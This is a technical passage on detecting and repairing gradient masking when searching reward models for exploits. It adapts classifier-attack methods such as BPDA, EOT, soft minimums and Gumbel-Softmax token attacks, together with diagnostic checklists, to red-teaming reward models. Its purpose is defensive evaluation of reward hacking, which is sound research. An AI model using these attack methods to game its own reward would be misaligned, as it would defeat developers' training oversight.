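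*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) measured the effect of the cut on a video generator. Differentiating through the last one, two, three and four steps gave overall quality scores of 53.16, 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38, while memory use rose from 56 to 75 gigabytes. The final gain was about the size of the variation between runs, which is a good reason to stop at four steps when the aim is better video. The experiment doesn't rule out that gradients through earlier steps would help an optimizer find exploits, because it measured only improvement in quality, and only over a short stretch of the chain.

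Wang, Niu and colleagues ran experiments that bear more directly on masking. They trained the same image generator on the same reward model using several methods of cutting and approximating the chain, and their three new methods reached higher training rewards than the older ones. The older methods had therefore levelled off, or at least slowed down, while the generator could still produce higher-scoring images. Those images may have been better or merely overrated, but either way a plateau under one pathwise method is clearly not the reward model's maximum.

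This form of masking comes from the generator and its training method. The reward model's own gradient may be fine, and an attack that adjusts the pixels directly would show that. Score-function training also avoids the product of derivatives. Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the score-function estimate that grows with the number of steps and dimensions but doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives. In their experiment with a double pendulum, a chaotic system, the pathwise estimate became noisier than the score-function estimate as the simulation grew longer.

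### Tree ensembles

A developer might build a reward model without a neural network, by computing a few dozen features of an output, such as its length or sharpness, and combining them with gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree checks whether certain features exceed set values and returns a constant that depends on the results. The sum of many trees is therefore a step function, whose gradient is 0 everywhere except at the steps, where it doesn't exist.

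Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.01 at each of 100 edges spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and is flat between them. The overall slope is 0.5. A generator with $\theta=0$ and $\sigma=0.5$ gets a score-function gradient of 0.48, close to that slope, but a pathwise gradient of 0. With $\sigma=0.001$, nearly all the generator's outputs would fall on one step, and the score-function gradient would be about 0 too.

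Trees are in one sense the least dangerous case, because standard software can't backpropagate through them at all, so nobody is likely to mistake the lack of a gradient for resistance to exploitation. The risk is greater when trees supply one term of a larger reward and the rest is differentiable, as in the earlier example of the drone and its gates.

### Masking and ordinary local optima

A search that follows the gradient can also stop because it has reached a local optimum, an output that scores higher than anything near it and lower than something far away. Consider a reward with two peaks,

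$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2} + 2e^{-(x-6)^2/2},$$

where outputs near 0 are good and outputs near 6 are bad. A generator with $\theta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ gets a gradient close to 0 from both estimators, and both are right, since moving a little in either direction would lower the expected score. The exploit scores above the good peak only beyond $x = 4.8$, nearly ten standard deviations away, so sampling from this generator won't reveal it.

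The literal definition of gradient masking includes a search stuck at a local optimum, because the gradient isn't useful for finding an error that exists. But local optima and masking in the narrower sense call for different responses. In the narrower sense, the pathwise estimate is wrong about how the expected score changes when the generator changes slightly, and a better gradient or enough samples would correct it. At a local optimum the gradient is already correct, so the search needs a different starting point or a generator that produces a wider range of outputs.

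Whether local optima count as gradient masking depends on scale. Take $R(x) = 0.5x + 0.05\sin(100x)$, a steady slope with small ripples that create local optima. An attack that adjusts a single output will climb to the nearest optimum and stop. A generator with $\sigma=0.5$ spreads its outputs over many ripples, so its expected score rises at a rate of 0.5, as it would without them. Individual pathwise gradient samples range from $-4.5$ to 5.5, so a usable estimate takes about 200 of them, while the score-function estimate needs about 8. For this generator the ripples are masking, but fairly harmless. Networks can learn much rougher surfaces during some kinds of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues distinguish this learned masking from masking that a designer builds in.

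If $\sigma$ shrinks to 0.005, the outputs span less than one ripple. The expected score then has nearly the same bumps as the reward, and both estimators lead to the nearest crest. Generators often lose variety during training, so samples from the end of a pathwise run may miss an exploit for the same reason the run did. Samples from the original generator, before any training on the reward, are more likely to include it.

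## Testing whether the gradient is informative

A developer can use scores alone to test whether a reward model's gradient is informative, without first deciding which outputs are exploits. An informative gradient predicts how fast the score will rise, and a search that follows it should reach scores at least as high as cruder searches do. No one has to judge outputs unless a search finds one with a surprisingly high score.

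### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a classifier masks its gradient. In each, a strong attack does worse than a weak one or fails at something that should be easy, which suggests that the strong attack isn't working. For a reward model, the natural comparison is between the highest scores that the strong and weak searches reach from the same starting outputs.

- *One step beats many.* A many-step attack can do anything a one-step attack can, so if it ends lower, it has probably got stuck. The developer moves each of a few hundred finished outputs up the gradient once, by the full distance allowed, and then repeats this with many small steps inside the same limit. The sign translates badly to training, because one huge update usually ruins a generator no matter how good the gradient is.
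- *Gradient-free attacks beat gradient attacks.* Gradient-free attacks use less information and should lose. The developer trains the same generator with a pathwise and a score-function method, allows both the same number of reward evaluations, and compares the scores. This translates well.
- *An unconstrained attack falls short.* With no limit on the changes, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class, so the attack should always succeed. Reward models offer no such guarantee. Raw scores have no maximum, and perhaps no output at all brings a sigmoid to 0.99. A workable target is the highest score of any known output, since an unconstrained attack could in principle produce that output too.
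- *Random sampling finds what the gradient missed.* Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Random pixels almost never look like an image, so for a reward model the samples should come from the original generator. The developer compares the best of them with the best of equally many samples from the pathwise-trained generator, on the same prompts.
- *A larger feasible set does not raise the score.* The developer weakens the KL penalty or enlarges the adapter and trains again. This sign translates worst, because the score may already be near its ceiling. Comparing logits instead of sigmoid scores helps a little.

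The signs of gradient masking don't always appear together. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained digit classifiers with a method that clips the training updates and adds noise to them, so that the network reveals little about individual training examples. On three of these networks, the success rate of a gradient attack stopped rising even with more steps or larger changes. A gradient-free attack limited to small changes fooled the same networks 81% to 95% of the time, compared with 19% for an ordinary network of the same design. Yet an unconstrained attack succeeded on every image, so a tester who ran only that attack would not have flagged any of the three.

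A gradient-free attack that does worse than a gradient attack isn't very reassuring either. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a network that kept 41% accuracy under a gradient-free attack and 11.5% under a gradient attack, as expected when the gradient is informative. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

The unconstrained attack can also raise false alarms. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran it on six published defences, and it failed on some images against all six. It failed on three or four images out of ten against one of these defences, a network trained with extra unlabeled images. But when Gomes ran an unconstrained attack on the same network, it misclassified every image. Failure evidently depends on the attack as well as the model.

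Pintor and colleagues also found failures unrelated to the gradient. Several widely used attack programs return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one fooled the classifier. Against one defence, this hid successful attacks on 33% of images. The equivalent mistake with a reward model is to inspect only the final generator, so the developer should keep the highest-scoring outputs from the whole run.

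Other attacks stop too early. An ensemble of classifiers had 48% accuracy after 10 gradient steps and 0% after 100. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues track the best value found so far and measure how much of the total improvement came in the last 10 steps. If that share is 1% or more, the attack hasn't converged. Similarly, a reward curve that is still rising at the end of training is a sign that the optimization stopped too early.

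Pintor and colleagues applied these checks, along with the numerical ones described below, to seven defences that had kept between 32% and 95% accuracy in their original evaluations. After they fixed the problems they found, no defence kept more than 9%. Most of the seven had already been broken by other researchers, so the result shows that the checks catch known failures, but not how many unknown failures the checks would miss.

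### Comparing two estimates of the same gradient

A more direct test is to estimate the policy gradient both ways at the same parameters. Let $\bar g_1$ be the average of $N$ pathwise samples and $\bar g_0$ the average of $N$ score-function samples from separate outputs. Suh and colleagues use two quantities that make the comparison precise. One is the difference between the estimates,

$$B = \lVert \bar g_1 - \bar g_0 \rVert.$$

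The other is a confidence bound $\epsilon$, chosen so that $\bar g_0$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the true gradient $\nabla J$ with high probability. When it does, the triangle inequality gives

$$B - \epsilon \;\le\; \lVert \bar g_1 - \nabla J \rVert \;\le\; B + \epsilon.$$

If $B$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the pathwise estimate is therefore off by at least $B-\epsilon$. If both are small, it is nearly right.

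Suh and colleagues developed these quantities for training. Their "alpha-order" estimator is the mixture $\alpha \bar g_1 + (1-\alpha)\bar g_0$. It sets $\alpha$ to the value that minimizes the measured variance, unless $\epsilon + \alpha B$ would then exceed a tolerance $\gamma$, in which case it lowers $\alpha$. If $\epsilon$ alone exceeds $\gamma$, it uses only the score-function estimate.

The limit is necessary because measured variance can be badly misleading. Weighting by variance alone sets

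$$\alpha = \frac{\hat V_0}{\hat V_0 + \hat V_1},$$

where $\hat V_0$ and $\hat V_1$ are the measured variances of the score-function and pathwise samples. If every pathwise sample is 0, as with a stepped reward, then $\hat V_1 = 0$ and the wrong estimate gets all the weight. A steep but continuous reward has almost the same effect. Suh and colleagues prove that empirical bias implies a true variance of at least roughly $\Delta^2/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the error and $\beta$ the probability of the rare samples that would correct it. For the ramp of width 0.001 in the previous section, this comes to 108, though most batches showed no variance at all. Pathwise samples that agree closely with one another are therefore no reassurance.

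For $\epsilon$, Suh and colleagues use a Bernstein bound,

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2V\ell}{N}} + \frac{2M\ell}{3N}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{d+1}{\delta},$$

where $V$ is the mean squared length of a score-function sample, $M$ is the largest distance of a sample from the mean, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. They estimate $V$ and $M$ from the samples themselves and acknowledge that this isn't fully rigorous.

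For the stepped reward in the previous section, with $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ falls to the size of the true gradient after about 600 samples, and the pathwise error starts to become visible. The rougher standard of two standard errors requires less than a third as many samples.

The number of score-function samples needed to estimate the gradient grows with dimension. Onoda and colleagues work through a simple case in which the reward is the sum of $d$ coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise. Estimating the whole gradient to within half its length then takes about $4(d+1)$ samples, which is 516 for 128 coordinates and 4 million for a million coordinates.

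The developer can use fewer samples by comparing the two estimates along a single direction. In the same example, checking the slope along the pathwise gradient takes about 8 samples, whatever the dimension. This shows whether the score rises as fast as the gradient predicts, but it can't reveal a direction that the gradient misses. If the reward includes a bonus for legible text, the developer should also check the direction that makes legible outputs more likely.

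Another option leaves the generator out. For a finished output $x$ and standard normal noise $\xi$, a smooth reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla R(x+\sigma\xi)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(x+\sigma\xi)\,\xi\right].$$

If the two sides agree but the full gradients don't, the problem is probably in the path through the generator, for instance a backward pass that stops after a few denoising steps. This version also works for generators that are deterministic given their starting noise, as many image generators are, and that assign no usable probabilities to their outputs.

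The developer should first try the code on a reward with a known gradient, such as average brightness. Suh and colleagues similarly compared the two estimates on a one-step problem to confirm that their analytic gradients were correct.

### What the 2026 follow-up changes

Onoda and colleagues found the alpha-order estimator hard to use. They had to set the tolerance $\gamma$ anywhere from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. With only 10 samples, the method also gave no weight to useful pathwise gradients. If the method were used as a diagnostic, this would be a false alarm caused by a wide $\epsilon$. It makes more sense to report $B$ and $\epsilon$ relative to the length of the gradient, and to call the result inconclusive when $\epsilon$ is large.

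They propose a test that avoids the noisy score-function estimate. It trusts the pathwise gradient if

$$\hat V_1 + \epsilon_v \;\ge\; \frac{2(1-c)\,\hat V[R]}{\sigma^2} - 2\lVert \bar g_1\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat V[R]$ is the variance of the scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\epsilon_v$ allows for error in $\hat V_1$, and $c$ sets how far the reward may depart from a quadratic. The reasoning is that if scores vary a lot between nearby outputs, the gradients should be large or should vary too. They used $c=0.3$ throughout, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same performance.

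In the linear example, their statistic needs about $(d+1)/2$ times fewer samples than the score-function estimate for the same relative precision. A simulation with 128 coordinates gave a ratio of 65.5. The statistic has an advantage even in one dimension when the reward is a step function. If one output in a batch crosses the threshold, the scores vary while every gradient is 0, and the test correctly rejects the gradient. With the threshold two standard deviations away, this happens in 90% of batches of 100.

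But the test can miss a stepped term when the reward also has a smooth one. Suppose the reward also rises with another feature of the output, at a slope of 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the right-hand side becomes $1.4 \times (0.25 + 0.089) - 2 \times 0.25 = -0.03$, so the test accepts the pathwise gradient, even though that gradient still has no component toward the bonus. When a reward is a sum of several terms, testing each term separately is therefore safer.

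A large $B$ can also come from noise in the pathwise estimate, which was the bigger problem in Onoda and colleagues' robot-control tasks. Repeating the comparison with more pathwise samples helps to tell noise from bias, because the extra samples reduce noise but not the error from a true step.

### Plots and numerical checks

Plotting the score along the gradient helps to explain a disagreement. Gomes plotted the loss of image classifiers as each image moved along its gradient. The loss rose quickly and stayed high for undefended networks, and rose much less for networks that seemed truly robust. For networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so the gradient pointed to a small bump in the loss.

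For a reward model, the plot should show $R(x+tu)$ against the distance $t$, with $u$ set first to the gradient direction and then to a few dozen random directions. In $d$ dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically $1/\sqrt d$ of the slope along the gradient. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, the slope along the gradient should therefore be nearly 900 times steeper than along a typical random direction. If some random directions raise the score about as fast as the gradient does, the gradient is wrong or is accurate only extremely close to $x$.

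The same evaluations give a numerical check on the slope,

$$\frac{R(x+hu)-R(x-hu)}{2h} \approx \nabla R(x)\cdot u.$$

If the two sides disagree at every step size $h$, that suggests a bug or an operation with no useful derivative. If they agree for small $h$ but not for larger ones, the surface is rough. If they disagree only for very small $h$, the likely cause is rounding of the scores, and the plot will look like a staircase.

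Some numerical problems can be detected without a plot. Pintor and colleagues check for two of them on ten inputs before running an attack, because a broken gradient would make the full attack a waste of time. One check detects gradients that are exactly zero or that produce an error when computed. It flags defensive distillation, whose accuracy was 95% under an attack on its saturated probabilities but fell to 1% when the attack used the logits.

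The other check looks for rough surfaces. It evaluates the loss $L_0$ at the input and $L_i$ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, and computes

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|.$$

A value of 10% or more is a warning. The formula needs a change before it is used on a reward model, because preference training determines only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the preferences unchanged but make the surface look almost perfectly smooth. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores across ordinary outputs solves this problem.

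The number of zero gradients also needs to be compared with a baseline, since ordinary networks have some. In the networks that Boenisch and colleagues identified as masked, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. Their average could look unremarkable, so the developer should inspect the whole distribution and count infinite and undefined values separately.

The developer can test for rounding by recomputing the scores and gradients in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and counting how many tied scores are no longer tied. The developer can then compare the gradient of the final score with that of the logit to see whether saturation is part of the problem.

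### A defence that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations whenever the network runs, and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

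Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers on 100 classes, with and without the noise. They attacked each network with 10 gradient steps from each of 5 random starting points, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which here meant averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise. The networks' accuracy under attack was as follows:

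| Where the noise enters | Gradient from one draw | Average of 25 draws |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50.9% | n/a |
| Weights, one noise level per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Weights, one per channel | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Weights, one per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Activations, one per layer | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Activations, one per channel | 55.9% | 43.3% |

The noise seems to add 4 to 12 points of robustness when the attack uses a single draw, but it lowers robustness by 3 to 8 points when the attack averages over draws. A vision transformer showed the same reversal on a smaller scale. Its accuracy was 27.2% without noise, about 30% to 31% with noise against the ordinary attack, and about 26% with noise when the attack averaged over 5 draws.

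The masking here was partial, since most of the networks' robustness came from adversarial training and remained under the better attack. The noisy gradients were probably still accurate enough for multi-step attacks to beat single-step ones and for larger perturbations to make attacks more successful, so the checklist's signs of masking didn't appear. The checklist is better at detecting a gradient that fails outright than one that makes a model look 15 points more robust than it is.

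Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the checklist, but note that even this may not catch everything. Comparing $\bar g_1$ with $\bar g_0$ may also miss this kind of masking, because a large batch averages over the reward model's randomness as well as the generator's. A simple extra check is to compute the gradient for the same output several times with different internal draws and measure the cosine similarity between the results. The randomness is harmless if the similarity is close to 1, but a short attack needs averaging if it is close to 0.

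### Measuring the degree of masking

Masking can be partial, so a measure of it needs more than two values. Gomes proposes several measures and finds two the most useful. One is the cosine similarity between the changes made by a one-step attack and a 10-step attack. The other is the average cosine similarity between the accumulated changes at consecutive steps of the longer attack. Both are high when the initial gradient points roughly toward where the attack ends up.

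For changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, the one-step and 10-step attacks had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.77 on nine published defences with no sign of masking. On two others that did show signs of masking, the similarity was 0.45 and 0.48. Those two kept 67.5% and 73.5% accuracy under an ordinary gradient attack but only 39% under AutoAttack. The two most heavily masked networks, both trained on one-step attacks, had a similarity of 0.07.

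However, two ordinary networks with no defence also scored 0.06 and 0.07, although the gradient attack reduced both to 0% accuracy. A low similarity shows that the surface curves sharply near the starting point, but an attack that takes many steps may still succeed. The measure is therefore useful mainly for comparing models that already appear robust. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the network's architecture, so each architecture needs its own reference model. He adds that the measures are based on intuition and experiments, without a supporting theory.

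Another measure is linearization error, the gap between a network's output at a nearby point and the output its gradient predicts there, divided by the actual output. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 on the nine unmasked published defences and from 2.0 to 11.3 on the networks with signs of masking. Undefended networks again looked masked, at 3.9 to 5.4. For a reward model, the divisor should be the change in score, because the score's zero point is arbitrary.

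These measures can also miss masking. If a reward combines a steady slope with a stepped bonus, every gradient points the same way until the search crosses the step. Both similarities are then 1, although the gradient carries no information about the bonus. The measures detect gradients that change direction quickly, so they complement the comparison with a score-function estimate but can't replace it.

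### What a passed or failed check supports

If $B$ clearly exceeds $\epsilon$ and more pathwise samples don't close the gap, the pathwise run was following a wrong gradient at the parameters tested. Its failure to find exploits is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has none. The wrong gradient isn't evidence that exploits exist, because a reward model without exploits could also round its scores or have a noisy gradient. The next step is to repair the gradient or search without it.

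A gradient-free search that reaches a higher score provides something more concrete, an output that the pathwise search missed and that someone can judge.

Agreement between the estimates means only that small changes to this generator affect the expected score roughly as the pathwise gradient predicts, with an error of at most $B+\epsilon$. This holds only near the parameters tested. Saturation and loss of variety often appear late in training, so the developer should run the comparison at the beginning, middle and end.

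Passing every check doesn't show that a reward model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none. Planting a known exploit is a useful further test because it shows whether the search as a whole can find one. If the estimates agree throughout training, the score has stopped rising, and gradient-free searches find no higher score, masking probably doesn't explain why the search found no exploits. Exploits may still lie beyond a local optimum or outside the feasible set.

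## Repairing the gradient and attacking again

When a reward model's gradient is uninformative, a developer can often construct a more informative gradient and repeat the attack. Athalye and colleagues did this for image classifiers with three techniques, one for each kind of obfuscated gradient. The techniques should also work on reward models, but researchers have tried only some of them, mostly to improve a generator's outputs rather than to look for exploits.

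### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Many defences put a preprocessing step $g$, such as JPEG compression, in front of an ordinary classifier $f$. The defended model then computes $f(g(x))$, and if $g$ has no useful derivative, backpropagation stops there. But preprocessing leaves an image looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can differentiate as if $g$ were the identity:

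$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_y f(y)\Big|_{y=g(\hat x)}.$$

At each step, the attacker runs the current image $\hat x$ through the real $g$ and the real $f$, backpropagates through $f$ alone, and applies the resulting gradient directly to $\hat x$. This is the simplest case of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If $g$ isn't close to the identity, the attacker can backpropagate through a differentiable approximation of $g$. The same method works for a layer in the middle of a network.

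The replacement applies only to the backward pass because the attack would otherwise optimize a different model. Suppose $g$ rounds a pixel to 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score $f$ is 0.3 at 0.5, 0.9 at 0.7 and 0.6 at 1. An attack that ignores the rounding on both passes settles at 0.7 with an apparent score of 0.9, but the real model rounds 0.7 to 0.5 and returns 0.3. If the forward pass keeps the real rounding, the attack measures the slope at 0.5, where the score increases with the pixel value, so it raises the pixel until it rounds to 1 and reaches the true best score of 0.6. The slope at 1 then pushes the pixel back down, so the attacker has to save the best result found.

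Athalye and colleagues found that replacing $g$ in both the forward and backward passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another, thermometer encoding. BPDA's gradients are still approximate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of binary digits, one per threshold. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with a method that worked on the digits, and the classifier was still 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues kept the real digits on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they replaced the digit for threshold $k/l$ with the ramp $\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1)$, which starts to rise where the digit switches from 0 to 1. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

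The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having trained only against the designers' weaker attack. In the designers' own results, adversarial images made on a different model without the encoding had cut accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack did, which is one of the usual warning signs.

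### Expectation over Transformation

If a classifier applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, the attacker should raise the average loss over the distribution $T$ of transformations. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

so Expectation over Transformation (EOT) draws several transformations at each step, computes the gradient under each, and moves along the mean. Against a defence that randomly drops neurons, Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step were enough.

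Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' strongest attack optimized each image against a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. They applied EOT over the whole distribution of patterns, and accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

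An attacker can combine BPDA and EOT when a defence is both random and non-differentiable, but doing so multiplies the computation required. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a defence that cleans images before classifying them. One of its attacks takes 20 BPDA steps with 10 independent cleaning runs per step, or 200 runs per image.

### Reparameterization

Sometimes $g$ is itself a long optimization loop, and the gradient through it vanishes or explodes. The attacker can then write the input as $x = h(z)$ and search over $z$, with a differentiable function $h$ that satisfies

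$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

This limits the search to inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. On those inputs $f(g(x))$ equals $f(h(z))$, so the attacker never has to differentiate through the loop.

Defense-GAN, a defence for images of handwritten digits, uses gradient descent to replace each image with the closest one that a generator $G$ can produce. The natural choice is $h = G$, so Athalye and colleagues searched for images $G(z)$ that looked like the original digit and fooled the classifier. They always succeeded, with changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

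But these images failed against the actual defence. Its search for the closest image was imprecise, so the defence altered them slightly and undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 55%. How well reparameterization works therefore depends on how closely the real code meets the condition on $h$.

### What changes for a reward model

The table lists the corresponding repairs for a reward model.

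| Obstacle | Repair | Added cost | Tried on reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated sigmoid | Differentiate the logit | Almost none | Inferred from classifiers |
| Minimum over steps | Soft minimum on the backward pass | Almost none, but a temperature to tune | Inferred from BPDA |
| Discrete tokens | Gumbel-Softmax or straight-through gradient | A blend over the vocabulary at each position | Yes, including in an attack |
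| Dropout or varying judge prompts | Average over $k$ draws | $k$ times the reward-model computation | Inferred from classifiers |
| Long sampling chain | Backpropagate through the last few steps | Cheaper than the full chain, but early steps get no guidance | Yes, to improve images |
| No usable gradient | Train a smooth copy and attack that | Many scored outputs, training and retraining | Yes, to improve images |

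With every repair, the attack optimizes a stand-in that differs from the original reward model, so only the original's score on the finished output counts. If the stand-in rates an output highly and the original doesn't, the attack has found an error in the stand-in.

### Logits and soft minimums

The logit repair is the easiest, and it exposed the masked gradients of the ballot classifiers and of defensive distillation. It typically fails when an attack raises the average logit of many outputs at once, because the attack can end up mostly raising logits that barely affect the score. Moving one output's logit from 10 to 20 adds 10 to the total but only 0.000045 to the score, while moving another from $-2$ to 2 adds 4 to the total and 0.76 to the score. Attacking each output separately, or ignoring logits above some ceiling, avoids this.

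The minimum over steps has a correct gradient almost everywhere, but an attack that follows it can still work badly. Suppose a solution's three steps score 0.40, 0.42 and 0.90, so the solution scores 0.40. The attack can adjust two features of the text. Each unit of the first raises step one's score by 1 and lowers step two's by 1. Each unit of the second raises both scores by 0.5. Neither feature affects step three.

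The gradient of the hard minimum depends only on step one, so it mostly points toward increasing the first feature. A move of length 0.1 along it raises step one to 0.51 but lowers step two, and with it the solution's score, to 0.35. The next move follows the gradient of step two and undoes the change to the first feature. After two moves the score is 0.44, and the attack keeps zigzagging.

The soft minimum

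$$m_\tau(r) = -\tau \log \sum_i e^{-r_i/\tau}$$

has the derivative $w_i = e^{-r_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}$ with respect to step $i$'s score. With $\tau = 0.1$, the weights are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.004. The effects of the first feature nearly cancel, so the gradient points mainly toward the second, which helps both steps. A move of the same length gives scores of 0.47 and 0.45, so the solution's score is 0.45, and a second move brings it to 0.50.

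At the start, the soft minimum is 0.34 and the true minimum is 0.40, so the attack should use the soft minimum only for the gradient and record the true minimum after every move. The temperature changes how much weight each step gets, but no temperature lets the attack delete a step. At $\tau = 0.01$, step one gets 88% of the weight and the zigzag largely returns. At $\tau = 1$, step three gets 23%, although raising its score would achieve nothing.

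Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this repair might have mattered in *Reward Under Attack*. Their gradient attack failed on a process reward model that takes the minimum of its step scores, and they suggest that raising one step's score lowered others. They report no attack with a soft minimum, so their result doesn't show whether the reward model was robust or just hard to optimize with gradients.

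Athalye and colleagues had a similar problem with a detector that flagged adversarial images by their distances to their nearest neighbours. An attack that followed the gradient of those distances never succeeded, because moving an image changes which neighbours are nearest. They instead ignored the detector and made images that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. If a reward model has a term that is hard to attack by following its gradient, an attack that drops the term is therefore worth trying, with the results then checked on the full score.

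### Tokens

The straight-through version of Gumbel-Softmax is a form of BPDA. It uses the real token on the forward pass and the blend of tokens on the backward pass. *UniRL* (2025) gives the formulas.

Tiwari and colleagues used a Gumbel-Softmax attack to optimize 100 extra tokens for 1,000 steps, with a growing penalty that pushed each blend of tokens toward a single token. The attack raised one process reward model's average score for eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, which is direct evidence that a token repair can find exploits.

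Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) compare the options more closely in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*. They used a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time. Before each step, they adjusted the token probabilities along the gradient of a reward model. One method fed the reward model blends of tokens, which amounts to using the stand-in on both passes. Another fed it real tokens and used the blends only for the gradient. Their own method mixed the blend and the real token at each position, giving the real token more weight where the language model was less certain.

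They scored the finished text with the original reward model and kept the best of four answers. On one set of prompts, the average scores at two sampling temperatures were as follows:

| Method | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no gradient | 0.18 | 2.99 |
| Blends on both passes | 2.19 | 3.95 |
| Real tokens forward, blends backward | 2.95 | 3.62 |
| Mixture of the two | 3.07 | 3.91 |

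The rule from classifiers, to use the stand-in only on the backward pass, held at the low temperature but not at the high one. The gap at the high temperature is close to the reported uncertainty, but the reversal is clearer on a second set of prompts, where the blends trailed by 0.68 to 1.67 at the low temperature and led by 2.30 to 1.87 at the high one. Tejaswi and colleagues' analysis suggests that this happens because the straight-through method measures the slope at one sampled token and applies it to the whole distribution, which becomes less accurate as the distribution spreads out. A developer attacking a reward model should probably try both versions.

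The reward scores alone don't show whether the gradient found better answers or exploits. Tejaswi and colleagues also had a separate language model rate the answers. Up to three or four gradient steps per filling step, the reward and the rating generally rose together. Beyond four steps, the rating collapsed. On one set of prompts, the reward kept rising until about the fifth step, as would be expected from exploitation. On the other two sets, the reward also fell, so the extra steps probably just damaged the text.

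This kind of attack can also miss exploits when the generator and the reward model split text into different tokens. In one of the generator and reward model pairs that Tejaswi and colleagues used, the token overlap was only 45%. They gave the unmatched tokens an embedding of zero, so the reward gradient provided no information about them, and the attack would have trouble finding an exploit that depended on them.

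### Preprocessing and randomness

Studies of image-quality metrics, learned functions that score how good an image looks, come close to testing these repairs on reward models. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) concluded that flipping or rotating an image before scoring it could defeat attacks. Some of the same researchers repeated the test in *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024), using attacks that could differentiate through the defence.

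With no defence, the attacks shifted the scores by an average of 60% of the metric's range. Flipping the image reduced the shift to 10% when the attacker didn't know about the flip, but the shift was 88% when the attack took it into account. A flip can't offer real protection, since an attacker who knows about it can optimize the mirrored image. Resizing did almost as badly, with the shift rising from 14% to 81% when the attack accounted for it.

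Randomised defences held up better. The shift under random rotation rose only from 11% to 19%. Gushchin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adapting an attack to random transformations. But EOT is designed to do that, so the small rise is convincing only if the attack averaged over enough rotations.

Two of the defences, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colours, aren't differentiable, and Gushchin and colleagues tested them only against attackers who didn't know about them. Athalye and colleagues had broken JPEG compression and a similar colour reduction in classifiers with BPDA, using the identity function on the backward pass. The same attack would be an obvious next test for a quality metric or reward model that compresses its input. The attack could also use a differentiable imitation of JPEG on the backward pass. When Gushchin and colleagues used such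 an imitation as the defence itself, the shift rose from 12% to 32% once the attack could differentiate through it.

If the reward model uses dropout or random crops, the developer should average the gradient over new random draws at every step, because the attack can overfit to a fixed set, as happened when overfitting weakened the attack on random resizing. If the reward comes from a language model judge, the draws can be different wordings of the judge's instructions. In either case, the developer should score the final output on draws or wordings that the attack never used, and the score should stay high across most of them.

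### Long sampling chains

Developers already truncate backpropagation when they train image generators, for example with DRaFT. AlignProp instead saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, as Lamba and colleagues describe. This leaves enough memory to backpropagate through a longer chain, but it doesn't stop the gradient from vanishing or exploding.

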